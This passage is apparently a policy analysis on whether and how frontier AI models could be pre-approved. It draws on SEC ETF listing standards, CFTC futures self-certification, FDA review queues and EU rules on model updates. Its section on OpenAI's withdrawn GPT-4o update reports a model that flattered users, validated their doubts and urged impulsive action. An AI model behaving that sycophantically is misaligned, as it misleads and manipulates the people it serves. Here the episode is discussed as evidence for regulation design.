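Trusts holding three smaller coins, Solana, Litecoin and Hedera, began trading about six weeks after the order. A government shutdown had sent most of the SEC's staff home at the time, and under the old procedure the exchanges would have had to wait for them to return. The total number of launches is hard to establish because each exchange reports new listings on its own website. *Crypto ETFs Already Go Far Beyond Bitcoin* (Mauck, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a single manager, Grayscale, had ETFs or trusts tied to ten crypto assets, including Dogecoin.

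### How one product can qualify another

The futures test has no minimum trading volume. The contract only has to be listed and traded, and a futures exchange can list a new contract without prior approval from its own regulator. A futures exchange could therefore certify a contract on an obscure coin, and six months later a stock exchange could list a trust that holds the coin. No official would have to decide that the coin's market was hard to manipulate.

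When the SEC first approved bitcoin trusts in 2024, it relied on statistics showing that bitcoin's market price moved closely with the price of bitcoin futures, so someone watching the futures market would probably notice manipulation elsewhere. The generic standards don't require such statistics for other coins. If most trading in a coin takes place on lightly regulated foreign platforms, data from a small US futures market may reveal very little about manipulation there.

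The ETF test allows a similar shortcut. An ETF can list under Rule 6c-11, which has no limits on assets, and its exposure to a coin then qualifies a trust that holds the same coin. If the ETF later sells its position, the trust can stay listed. The SEC argues that delisting the trust for this reason could disrupt the market, and that exchanges could still act if the ETF had reduced its exposure because of a regulatory problem. The arrangement still resembles the 510(k) system for medical devices, where a product can remain a valid predicate after its manufacturer has withdrawn it.

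Some sponsors have clearly designed products around the criteria. Only an investment company can use Rule 6c-11, and a fund's status as one depends on its securities business. According to K&L Gates, ETFs commonly gain exposure to commodities and other non-securities assets through wholly owned subsidiaries, some in the Cayman Islands. The practice is legal and often has a tax purpose. But the SEC has now asked whether shares in such a subsidiary should count as part of a securities business, and why sponsors want to register these funds as investment companies.

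Evidence about futures contracts is weaker. Coinbase owns a futures exchange and stores the coins for many US crypto funds, so it has a commercial reason to list contracts that would help new trusts qualify. That doesn't prove it listed any contract for this purpose, and an exchange has ordinary reasons to offer futures on a popular coin.

The investment firm Multicoin pointed out a different weakness before the SEC approved the standards. The Intermarket Surveillance Group decides its own membership, so if it relaxed its requirements, assets that hardly trade could start to pass the first test. Multicoin suggested that the exchanges eventually replace this test with one based on the asset itself. The SEC treated the suggestion as outside the scope of its decision.

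### Futures that exchanges certify themselves

A futures contract fixes a price today for a sale at a later date. Farmers and airlines use futures to protect against price changes, while speculators use them to bet on those changes. Until 2000, a US exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for each new type of contract. The exchange had to show that the contract served an economic purpose and did not harm the public interest. The law gave the CFTC up to a year to decide, but by the late 1990s a fast track had cut this to weeks for many contracts.

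The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 introduced self-certification, in which an exchange declares in writing that a contract complies with the law, including the requirement that the contract not be easy to manipulate. Trading can start on the next business day. The CFTC can ask for an explanation and act against a false certification, but the exchange no longer has to persuade it before trading starts.

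In January 2018 the CFTC reported that the government had approved fewer than 800 contracts from 1922 to 2000, and that exchanges had certified more than 12,000 since. The comparison exaggerates the growth in new products, because exchanges often certify many versions of one contract, such as electricity contracts for different delivery points. Many contracts also attract little trading. Still, an agency that took months to review each contract could not have approved so many.

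Bitcoin futures were the first major public test of self-certification for crypto. Two Chicago exchanges, CME and Cboe, certified contracts on 1 December 2017, and Cboe's began trading nine days later. The CFTC had already been talking to both exchanges for months, in a kind of individual review in which the public had no part. It persuaded them to share information with the markets where bitcoin itself traded and to require unusually large deposits from traders, eventually more than 40% of a contract's value.

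The Futures Industry Association, whose members include the firms that guarantee their customers' trades, complained about that secrecy. These firms contribute to a shared fund that covers losses when one of them fails, so a badly designed bitcoin contract could have cost firms that never offered it. They wanted a public discussion of the deposits and of whether bitcoin needed a separate fund.

Bitcoin reached almost $20,000 that December and lost more than 80% of its value over the next year. Many people who bought near the top lost heavily, but the futures contracts did not cause a clearing house, the institution that stands between buyers and sellers, to fail. The precautions the CFTC had negotiated may have helped. The market was also small, which makes it a poor guide to what would happen if a much larger new contract collapsed.

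Since 2010 the CFTC has had the power to ban event contracts on certain subjects, including war, terrorism and gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2023 it used this power to stop Kalshi, an exchange, from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. A federal judge overturned the ban the next year.

In January 2025 Kalshi certified contracts on sports results and offered them across the country. The CFTC did not stop them, and sports soon made up most of Kalshi's trading. Several states considered the contracts unlicensed gambling and ordered the company to stop, but federal courts disagreed about whether states had that power. McGee and Gillison described the legal status of event contracts as still unsettled in June 2026. Particle.news' *SEC Pauses Prediction‑Market ETF Filings and Seeks Public Comment* reports that the CFTC is now writing rules for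 event contracts.

A contract on a football match can meet the technical conditions for listing by being hard to manipulate and settling correctly every time. Whether people in every state should be able to bet on football through a futures exchange is a political question, but self-certification let a company decide it temporarily. By the time the courts considered it, the company had customers and a large business to defend.

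### The case for the criteria, and the case against

The strongest evidence for published criteria comes from ordinary ETFs. The SEC understood how they could fail because it had watched them for 27 years. It had also measured one of the main dangers, that shares would trade far from the value of the fund's holdings. Over the 15 years before the rule, the average end-of-day gap was only 0.07%, although it varied much more during the 2008 crisis. For a fund that tracks a large stock index, another seven-month review would probably have found nothing.

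Individual review had not kept out risky funds either. All 167 leveraged or inverse ETFs on the market at the end of 2018 operated under individual orders. More recently, the SEC approved products that aim for three times the daily return on bitcoin or ether futures, according to The Defiant's *SEC Clears 3x Bitcoin and Ether ETPs for Cboe Listing* (2026). The generic standards for trusts exclude leverage, so this specific approval let through something riskier than the published criteria allow.

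The danger is easy to miss because the products reset every day. Suppose bitcoin futures fall by 10% one day and rise by 11.1% the next, back to their starting price. A fund that triples the daily return falls by 30% and then rises by 33.3%, for a loss of 6.7%. An investor who holds the fund through months of ups and downs can lose money even if bitcoin gains.

Supporters of the crypto standards also argue that the alternative to a listed trust is often worse. Someone who can't buy a Solana trust through a stockbroker can buy Solana on a crypto platform, with fewer protections and a greater chance of theft. Galaxy Digital, a crypto company that would profit from more listings, told the SEC that the standards would help move investors into safer and better regulated products. That may be true of people who would have bought the coins anyway, but a trust sold through stockbrokers also attracts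 people who would never have opened an account on a crypto platform.

Critics have a good case that the criteria let through products whose main risks nobody had assessed. Rule 6c-11 was written to govern how a fund operates, and sponsors used it to sell funds with unusual holdings. The crypto standards cover whether an exchange can get information about trading, but not how likely a coin is to become worthless. Investment Executive reports that Crenshaw also worries investors will confuse these trusts with ETFs, which have different legal protections.

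None of this shows how much money investors lost because regulators stopped reviewing products individually. A fair test would compare similar products that reached the market by different routes, as researchers have done for some medical devices. It would also have to count the gains investors missed when regulators refused products. Bitcoin cost about $100 when the first trust applied to list and more than $40,000 when the SEC allowed one to, so some investors missed large gains during the ten years of refusals.

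The record shows most clearly that good criteria need experience with similar products. Rule 6c-11 followed about 300 individual orders for funds that mostly worked in the same way, and it has held up well for funds of that kind. The crypto standards followed 28 approvals involving two coins, and they already cover assets that behave differently. A regulator of frontier models would have even less experience to draw on in its first years, with perhaps a few dozen releases from a handful of developers, each more capable than the last. A model that can do something new would be closer to the event-contract funds, whose sponsors the SEC asked to wait even though the funds met the published conditions.

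Most of the losses from a bad ETF also fall on people who chose to buy it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who had no such choice. Regulators can therefore tolerate more losses from ETFs for the sake of choice and lower fees. A dangerous AI model is more like a financial product that threatens the whole system. Published criteria have a worse history with such products, since regulators relied on credit ratings and banks' own risk models before the 2008 crisis.

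## How long would AI models wait for individual review, and when is the wait worth it?

Sponsors of new exchange-traded funds used to wait a median of 213 days for an SEC order. Opponents of AI licensing fear that models would wait even longer. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points out that developers often build a model in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting but warns that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

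These comparisons come from slower kinds of regulation. Medical devices, most of which wait months for review, are a better guide because the FDA reviews thousands of them a year and publishes how long each type of application takes.

### How long medical devices wait

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) splits each wait into days the FDA spent reviewing the application and days it spent waiting for the company, usually to answer questions. The table shows averages for applications received in the year to September 2024, nearly all of which now have decisions.

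| Route | FDA's days | Company's days | Total | One in five took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 75 | 69 | 144 | 243 days |
| De Novo | 121 | 126 | 248 | 327 days |
| Premarket approval, no expert panel | 171 | 149 | 320 | 463 days |

Companies account for almost half of each wait, so more reviewers would shorten only part of it. A company can also wait and not get approval. The FDA granted only 29 of the 72 De Novo requests in the table and declined 18. The companies withdrew the other 25, or the FDA deleted them.

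The FDA aims to decide on a premarket approval within 180 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. It usually meets that goal, but with little time to spare. Applications from the 40th to the 80th percentile of review time took between 178 and 180 days. A deadline seems to set the normal length of a review as well as its maximum, so an AI model review with a 30-day deadline would probably take close to 30 days.

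Total waits can grow even when the agency meets its own deadlines. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that it decided 99% of 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 within its goal of 90 days. But it missed the goal for total time, which includes the company's days, by averaging 139 days against a target of 124. (This average is slightly lower than the one in the table because the FDA calculates it by a method agreed with industry.)

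Some published averages are much longer. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that premarket approvals granted in the first half of 2026 took almost 599 days on average, up from about 402 the year before. That average covers only 23 devices, and a few extreme cases drove the increase.

According to the same report to Congress, a 510(k) took 104 hours of staff time in fiscal year 2025, a De Novo request 717, and a premarket approval 2,077, which is about a year's work for one person. Premarket approval needs twenty times as much work as a 510(k) but takes only a little over twice as long, partly because six or more specialists may work on one application. A regulator with enough experts can examine a complicated product fairly quickly.

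### Paying for faster decisions

The United States sped up drug review by charging drug companies fees. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA uses the fees to hire reviewers and promises to meet deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

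It is harder to establish whether faster review made drugs less safe. The same audit found that about 3.1% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference too small to settle the question. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues reported a larger difference after also counting new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Within 16 years of approval, about 21% of drugs approved before the fees had received such a warning or left the market, compared with about 27% of those approved afterwards.

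In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On those figures, the faster system was clearly better. But the estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stay on sale with a warning.

All these comparisons are limited because the fees applied to nearly every new drug at once, so nobody can compare similar drugs with and without them, and because the drugs themselves changed over the period. The studies also can't easily separate the effects of extra staff from those of deadlines. Extra staff should make reviews better as well as faster, while a deadline may push a reviewer to approve a drug with questions still open. The safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, described in Section 1, suggest the deadlines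 are the more worrying part of the reform.

Device reviews now run under a similar arrangement. The FDA collected $420 million in device fees in fiscal year 2025, when the programme cost $683 million in total. Fees paid for about four-fifths of the programme's staff in the office that evaluates devices. The law also lets the FDA collect additional fees if it meets certain speed goals. An AI regulator funded on the same terms would have a financial incentive to decide quickly but not to decide well.

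Fees don't guarantee that a regulator can hire enough staff. The FDA narrowly missed its 2025 hiring goal for the device programme because of a government-wide hiring freeze. It made 79 of the 83 hires it had planned.

### Why queues suddenly get long

Suppose a single team can finish *m* reviews a year and developers submit *a* models a year. If submissions arrive at random, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is:

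T = 1 / (m − a)

Under Little's law, the average number of models waiting or under review equals the arrival rate, *a*, multiplied by the average time each model spends in the system, T. In this kind of queue, that number is a / (m − a), and dividing it by *a* gives the formula for T.

Little's law holds for nearly any stable queue, and it fits the FDA's figures well. The agency accepted 3,867 of the 510(k)s it received in fiscal year 2025, which took an average of 141 days. By that law, the FDA should have about 1,490 applications in progress at any time, and on 30 June 2026 it had 1,551.

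For a team that can finish 24 reviews a year, the formula gives these results:

| Submissions a year | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 1 month |
| 18 | 75% | 2 months |
| 22 | 92% | 6 months |
| 23 | 96% | 12 months |
| 24 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The review itself takes two weeks on average in every row, but at 22 submissions a year, a model spends five and a half months in line first. The wait is this long because the team can't save unused time for busier periods. If no models arrive in March and four arrive in April, the team needs spare time later to catch up, and a team that is busy 92% of the time has very little.

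The formula depends on several assumptions:

- submissions arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate
- review times vary a great deal, with many short reviews and a few very long ones
- the team reviews one model at a time, in order of arrival
- nobody withdraws, and the same conditions last long enough for the average to settle

Some of these assumptions would not hold for frontier AI. Developers often answer a rival's launch with their own, so submissions would bunch together and lengthen the queue. But there are few developers, and they could book reviews months ahead, which would shorten it. More uniform reviews would help too. If every review took exactly two weeks, the average wait at 22 submissions would be a little over three months instead of six, though it would still rise steeply as submissions approached capacity.

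Keeping the average wait at one month with 22 submissions a year would require a team able to finish 34. That team would have nothing to review for about a third of the year. A legislature looking for savings might well reduce the team, and the wait would then rise sharply.

### What happened when Europe ran short of certifiers

The European Union overloaded its system for reviewing medical devices with the Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. Private certifiers called notified bodies examine most devices above the lowest risk class. The regulation demanded more evidence from manufacturers and required every certifier to qualify again under stricter rules. Manufacturers of existing devices had to replace their old certificates by May 2024, so fewer certifiers had to review a very large number of devices at once, with more work for each.

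The European Commission reported that by October 2022, certifiers had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates still needed replacing. Hospitals could have lost devices that nobody considered dangerous, only because the certifiers could not finish the paperwork in time.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and met other conditions. The extension avoided shortages, but it left thousands of devices on sale under the weaker rules that the regulation was meant to replace. It also favoured established products, since new devices had no certificate to extend and had to wait for one.

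An AI law could repeat this mistake if it required developers to submit every model already on the market at the same time as their new ones. It would be safer to start with new models of the most dangerous kind and add others as the regulator hired staff.

### How many models CAISI would have to review

Anthropic and OpenAI made at least five major launches between June and early December 2026: Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Together, that is about ten a year. If Google, Meta and xAI each released models as often, the total would be about 25 a year, and the team in the table could not keep up.

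The number also depends on what counts as a release. GPT-5.6 was three models, and Anthropic released Mythos versions alongside Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Counting each model separately gives at least nine from the same launches, or about 18 a year from two developers. Many of these models would share most of a review, so the work would amount to fewer than 18 full reviews a year.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would be the obvious reviewer, but it is very small. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from part of a $10 million loan. At the FDA device programme's average payroll cost of $222,000 a person, $15 million would employ at most 67 people and leave nothing for computing. The FDA's device evaluation office had the equivalent of nearly 1,200 full-time staff on its review programme in 2025.

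CAISI's whole budget, spread over 25 launches, comes to $600,000 per launch. That would buy a useful test of one or two abilities, but CAISI also has to write standards, study foreign models and advise other agencies. IFP estimates that even a "limited" CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and create baseline standards, needs $26 million a year.

CAISI's funding may rise from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 under a plan in *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) from NIST, which houses CAISI. That would put it just above IFP's minimum. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Castro, who opposes mandatory approval, also supports a larger budget for CAISI, and White House science director Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

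CAISI is limited by its staffing and leadership as well as its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described it in November as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that establishing the centre in law could help it attract talent, because a hostile administration could not easily abolish it.

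CAISI can move quickly when it concentrates on one model, as it did in the thirteen days between GPT-5.6's preview and its public launch. That doesn't show that it could handle two models a month, or that thirteen days was enough to find the most serious problems.

### When a 30-day review pays for itself

A review is worth its delay if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the benefits people lose while they wait:

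(fall in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm) > (days of delay) × (cost per day)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a review delays a model by 30 days, each day of delay costs society $20 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The delay costs $600 million, or 0.6% of the cost of the disaster, so the review is worth the wait if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points.

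A review can't remove more risk than the model has. If the model has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, a review is worth the wait if it prevents 6% of such disasters. At a 1% chance, it would have to prevent 60% of them. At 0.1%, even a perfect review would not be worth the wait. A 30-day review is therefore hard to justify for every release but can be easy to justify for the few most dangerous ones.

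Each day of delay costs society only the extra value of having the new model sooner, because most customers can keep using the previous model or a competitor's. A developer that counts all the revenue the new model would have earned will exaggerate this cost. The daily cost could be close to zero for a small improvement, and much more than $20 million for a model that speeds up medical research.

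A review also causes no delay while the developer is still preparing the launch. If Tern Labs gives the regulator access to Heron 4 a month before it has finished its safeguards and customer documentation, a 30-day review may delay the launch by only a few days. Device manufacturers already consult their regulator early. In fiscal year 2025 they sent the FDA 4,502 requests for early feedback, more than the 4,151 510(k)s they submitted. The drawback for AI is that the developer may change the model after the regulator has tested it.

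The next table changes one or two of the invented values at a time.

| Case | Cost of delay | Harm the review could prevent | Required fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $600 million | $100 billion | 0.6 points |
| Six-month queue | $3.6 billion | $100 billion | 3.6 points |
| Withdrawal after release would stop half the harm | $600 million | $50 billion | 1.2 points |
| Defensive uses worth another $30 million a day | $1.5 billion | $100 billion | 1.5 points |
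| Same defensive uses, with early access for defenders | $570 million | $100 billion | 0.57 points |

The length of the queue affects whether review is worthwhile more than anything else in the table. Reviewers do the same work whether a model waits one month or six, but with a six-month wait the review has to prevent six times as much harm to be worthwhile. A well-designed review can therefore become a bad policy just because the agency is short of staff.

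Reviewers cost far less than delay. At the invented figure of $20 million a day, delaying one model by one day costs more than CAISI's annual budget. If fees on 25 launches a year paid for the $100 million agency Sexton wants, the developer would pay $4 million per launch, which is the cost of about five hours of delay. Even if delay cost a tenth of the invented figure, the fee would be worth paying to save two days.

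### Harm that lasts, and help that arrives late

The case for waiting is stronger when a release cannot be reversed. If a developer can withdraw a hosted model after the first signs of trouble, and this would stop half the damage, the review prevents only the other $50 billion. It must then lower the probability of that damage by 1.2 percentage points to justify the wait. Withdrawal would stop none of the damage from a model whose weights have been published, so the same review is twice as valuable and needs to lower the probability by only 0.6 points.

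Castro argues that foreign developers will continue to release open models, so a determined attacker may get the same abilities elsewhere. If an equally dangerous model would be available in a month, holding back the American one prevents only a month's worth of harm. This argument is strongest when the foreign model is as capable, which a regulator could check before deciding how long to hold a release.

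Delay can also cause harm when a model finds software vulnerabilities, because the people who repair them must work without its help. Suppose this defensive work is worth $30 million a day on top of the original $20 million. A 30-day delay then costs $1.5 billion, and the review has to lower the probability by 1.5 percentage points to justify the wait.

Staged access can recover most of this loss. Suppose the developer gives the model to selected hospitals, banks and software companies during the review, and they obtain 90% of the defensive value and 20% of the ordinary value. The cost of delay falls from $50 million a day to $19 million, or $570 million in total. The review is then slightly easier to justify than in the starting example, even though the model has much more valuable uses. Sexton recommends this arrangement, and Executive Order 14409 includes a version of it by giving trusted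 partners early access.

Early access also carries risk, because each additional partner is another place where somebody could steal or misuse the model. If early access raised the probability of the $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $100 million to the expected cost, which would still be far less than the cost of keeping the model from defenders. Small organizations may benefit less, because a rural hospital is less likely than a large bank to get early access or to have staff who can use the model.

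The calculation is not much help for the worst disasters. If the harm were $10 trillion, the review in the starting example would need to lower the probability by only 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. No test can measure a change that small, and anyone who takes the possibility of such a disaster seriously can make almost any review look worthwhile.

A regulator can still ask whether any result of the review would change its decision. If officials would approve Heron 4 whatever the tests showed, the 30-day review prevents harm only if the prospect of it made Tern more careful beforehand. If a bad result would lead them to require Tern to strengthen its safeguards or keep the weights private, the review could prevent a disaster. Before the 30 days begin, the regulator should know which results would change its decision.

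## When does an updated model need a new approval?

A regulator approves the version of a model that was tested, but developers keep changing their models after release. Requiring a new 30-day review for every change would delay repairs as long as new abilities. But without any further review, a developer could win approval for a cautious model and turn it into a very different one within months.

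The FDA, the European Union and AI developers have all written rules about which changes matter. (The proposed US FRONTIER Act would leave the meaning of "substantial modification" to later rulemaking.) The rules differ most in what they compare the updated model with.

### Six things that can change

| Change | Example | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Training the model to be friendlier or better at coding | It can add abilities or weaken refusals |
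| Safeguards | Replacing the classifier that blocks dangerous requests | Attackers may find new gaps, or harmless users may get more refusals |
| Tools | Connecting the model to a web browser or laboratory equipment | A model that could only describe an attack may become able to carry it out |
| System instructions | Editing the text that the developer places before every conversation | Tone and refusals can change within hours |
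| Computing effort per answer | Letting the model work for an hour instead of a minute | It may solve problems that it failed during testing |
| Access | Opening a model for vetted partners to the public | More people can misuse the same abilities |

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary EU code introduced in Section 2, lists further training, new tools and more computation per answer as changes that can undermine an earlier safety assessment. Of these, only further training necessarily changes the model's weights. A rule that required new approval only after further training would not apply if a developer connected an approved model to a laboratory robot.

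### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

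OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. A regulator with a published list of criteria would probably have passed the update too, unless the list included sycophancy. OpenAI ran its tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only on models that might be at the frontier, so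 an update like this one could have skipped them.

OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a good principle for a developer but would be a poor rule for a regulator concerned with catastrophes. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, and nothing suggests that the update made the model better at helping with weapons. The episode is more useful as evidence that a developer can misjudge the size of its own change.

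It also shows why developers should be able to make some changes without waiting for permission. OpenAI's first repair was a change to the system instructions, and a strict rule against unapproved changes would have kept the faulty version running while officials considered the fix. A regulator could let developers return to an approved version or tighten a safeguard immediately, as long as they reported the change afterwards.

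### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices can avoid filing a new application for every update by including a predetermined change control plan in their original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers premarket approval, 510(k) and De Novo applications, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

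Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from additional hospitals. The plan would also specify where the new scans come from, which scans the company must keep aside for testing, and how accurate the new version must be. If the new version found at least 92% of strokes with no more than 8% false alarms, the company could install it in hospitals. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

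The impact assessment has to consider how the planned changes affect one another and what they do together. OpenAI missed this sort of interaction. US law also guards against drift, because only the version that the FDA originally cleared can serve as a predicate for later devices, not a version that the maker has since altered under its plan.

It's unclear how many manufacturers use these plans, so it's hard to tell how much work they save. A plan has the structure of a class approval for future versions of a single product.

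The approach would suit some changes to frontier models. The fictional Tern Labs could plan to retrain its classifier whenever somebody found a new jailbreak, and specify the tests that each new classifier must pass. It could also plan to update the model's knowledge every month, provided the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities stayed below a fixed limit. But Tern can't describe in advance an ability it doesn't expect. A plan for "general improvements" would give the regulator almost nothing to check.

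### The EU's one-third rule

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when such a company becomes the legal provider of a new model. The usual sign is that the further training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the EU's general threshold for models with systemic risk, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original model is below that category, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

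The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. With a fixed limit, the same modification could cross the limit on a large model but not on a small one. A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the extra duties for such models.

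The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently come near the limit, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of small firms from rules that they could hardly follow. But the limit is a poor guide to danger, because somebody can strip the safety features from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines call the limit "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A dangerous modification that used little compute could meet that test, although a company that had stayed far below the limit would probably argue otherwise.

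Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the limit does not apply to the original developer. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Legally, it remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterwards. Tern could therefore retrain Heron 4 extensively, rename it Heron 5 and still have only one model.

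Tern must still reassess the model, because the duties on systemic risk last for the model's whole life. Under the EU code, a developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the changed version, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

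The code also requires developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their safety case. An FDA plan lists the changes a manufacturer may make without seeking new approval, while this list identifies events that should make a developer start again. Both commit the company before it has a finished update to sell. The word "materially" weakens the EU version, because the developer is the first to judge whether a change is big enough.

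### Reference models in the EU code

A developer that signs the EU code can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the older model, which they call a safe reference model:

- It went on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
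- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The newer model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
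- No known difference in its design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. A new version of Heron might count as similar for biological weapons but need a full assessment for cyberattacks. For any risk where it counts as similar, Tern can skip the outside evaluators that the code normally requires.

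In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos describes a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as his example. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. The provision works well for a family like this because the most capable model gets the full assessment. The developer can't use it for a new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

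The first condition for a reference model resembles the treatment of medical devices that were on sale before 1976. A model released before July 2025 can qualify even if nobody ever put it through the full assessment. The consequences are milder than for devices, because the newer model must not score higher than the reference model, and a model that only matches the best systems of mid-2025 is now well behind the frontier.

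The code doesn't say outright whether developers may build chains of comparison. Suppose Tern fully assesses Heron 3, releases Heron 4 as similarly safe, and then wants to use Heron 4 as the reference for Heron 5. The better reading is that it can't, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the code elsewhere describes models like Heron 4 as having had parts of that assessment "exempted and/or reduced". Tern could reply that Heron 4 completed every part the code required of it. Adding a sentence to the code that excludes such models would settle the matter and prevent the small permitted gains from adding up into predicate creep.

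If Heron 3 turned out to be unsafe and lost its status as a reference, the code would give Tern six months to find another reference for Heron 4 or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. This is better than the treatment of recalled medical devices, whose successors can stay on sale without anyone re-examining them. Six months is still a long time if the fault in Heron 3 is serious and Heron 4 shares it.

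### When developers reassess their own models

Developers also set triggers in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mainly uses a schedule, under which the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. The company doesn't publish a risk report with each release, but it does issue a system card, which describes the new model and its test results.

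Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

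The comparison in the first trigger is looser than it looks, because Anthropic counts an analysis in a system card, and each release comes with a system card. If every card discusses the relevant risks, the company in practice compares each model with its latest predecessor, so a series of modest improvements might never trigger an extra analysis. The regular risk reports limit this problem, since every public model must appear in one within six months.

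Earlier versions of developers' safety frameworks had more mechanical rules for when to reassess a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared a new model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for both training compute and better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to the model. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

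Fixed triggers caused practical difficulties. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, having used the extra time to get better results from the model. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. It also found that it could not reliably measure with its tests how far a model was from a dangerous threshold, although its policy had required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

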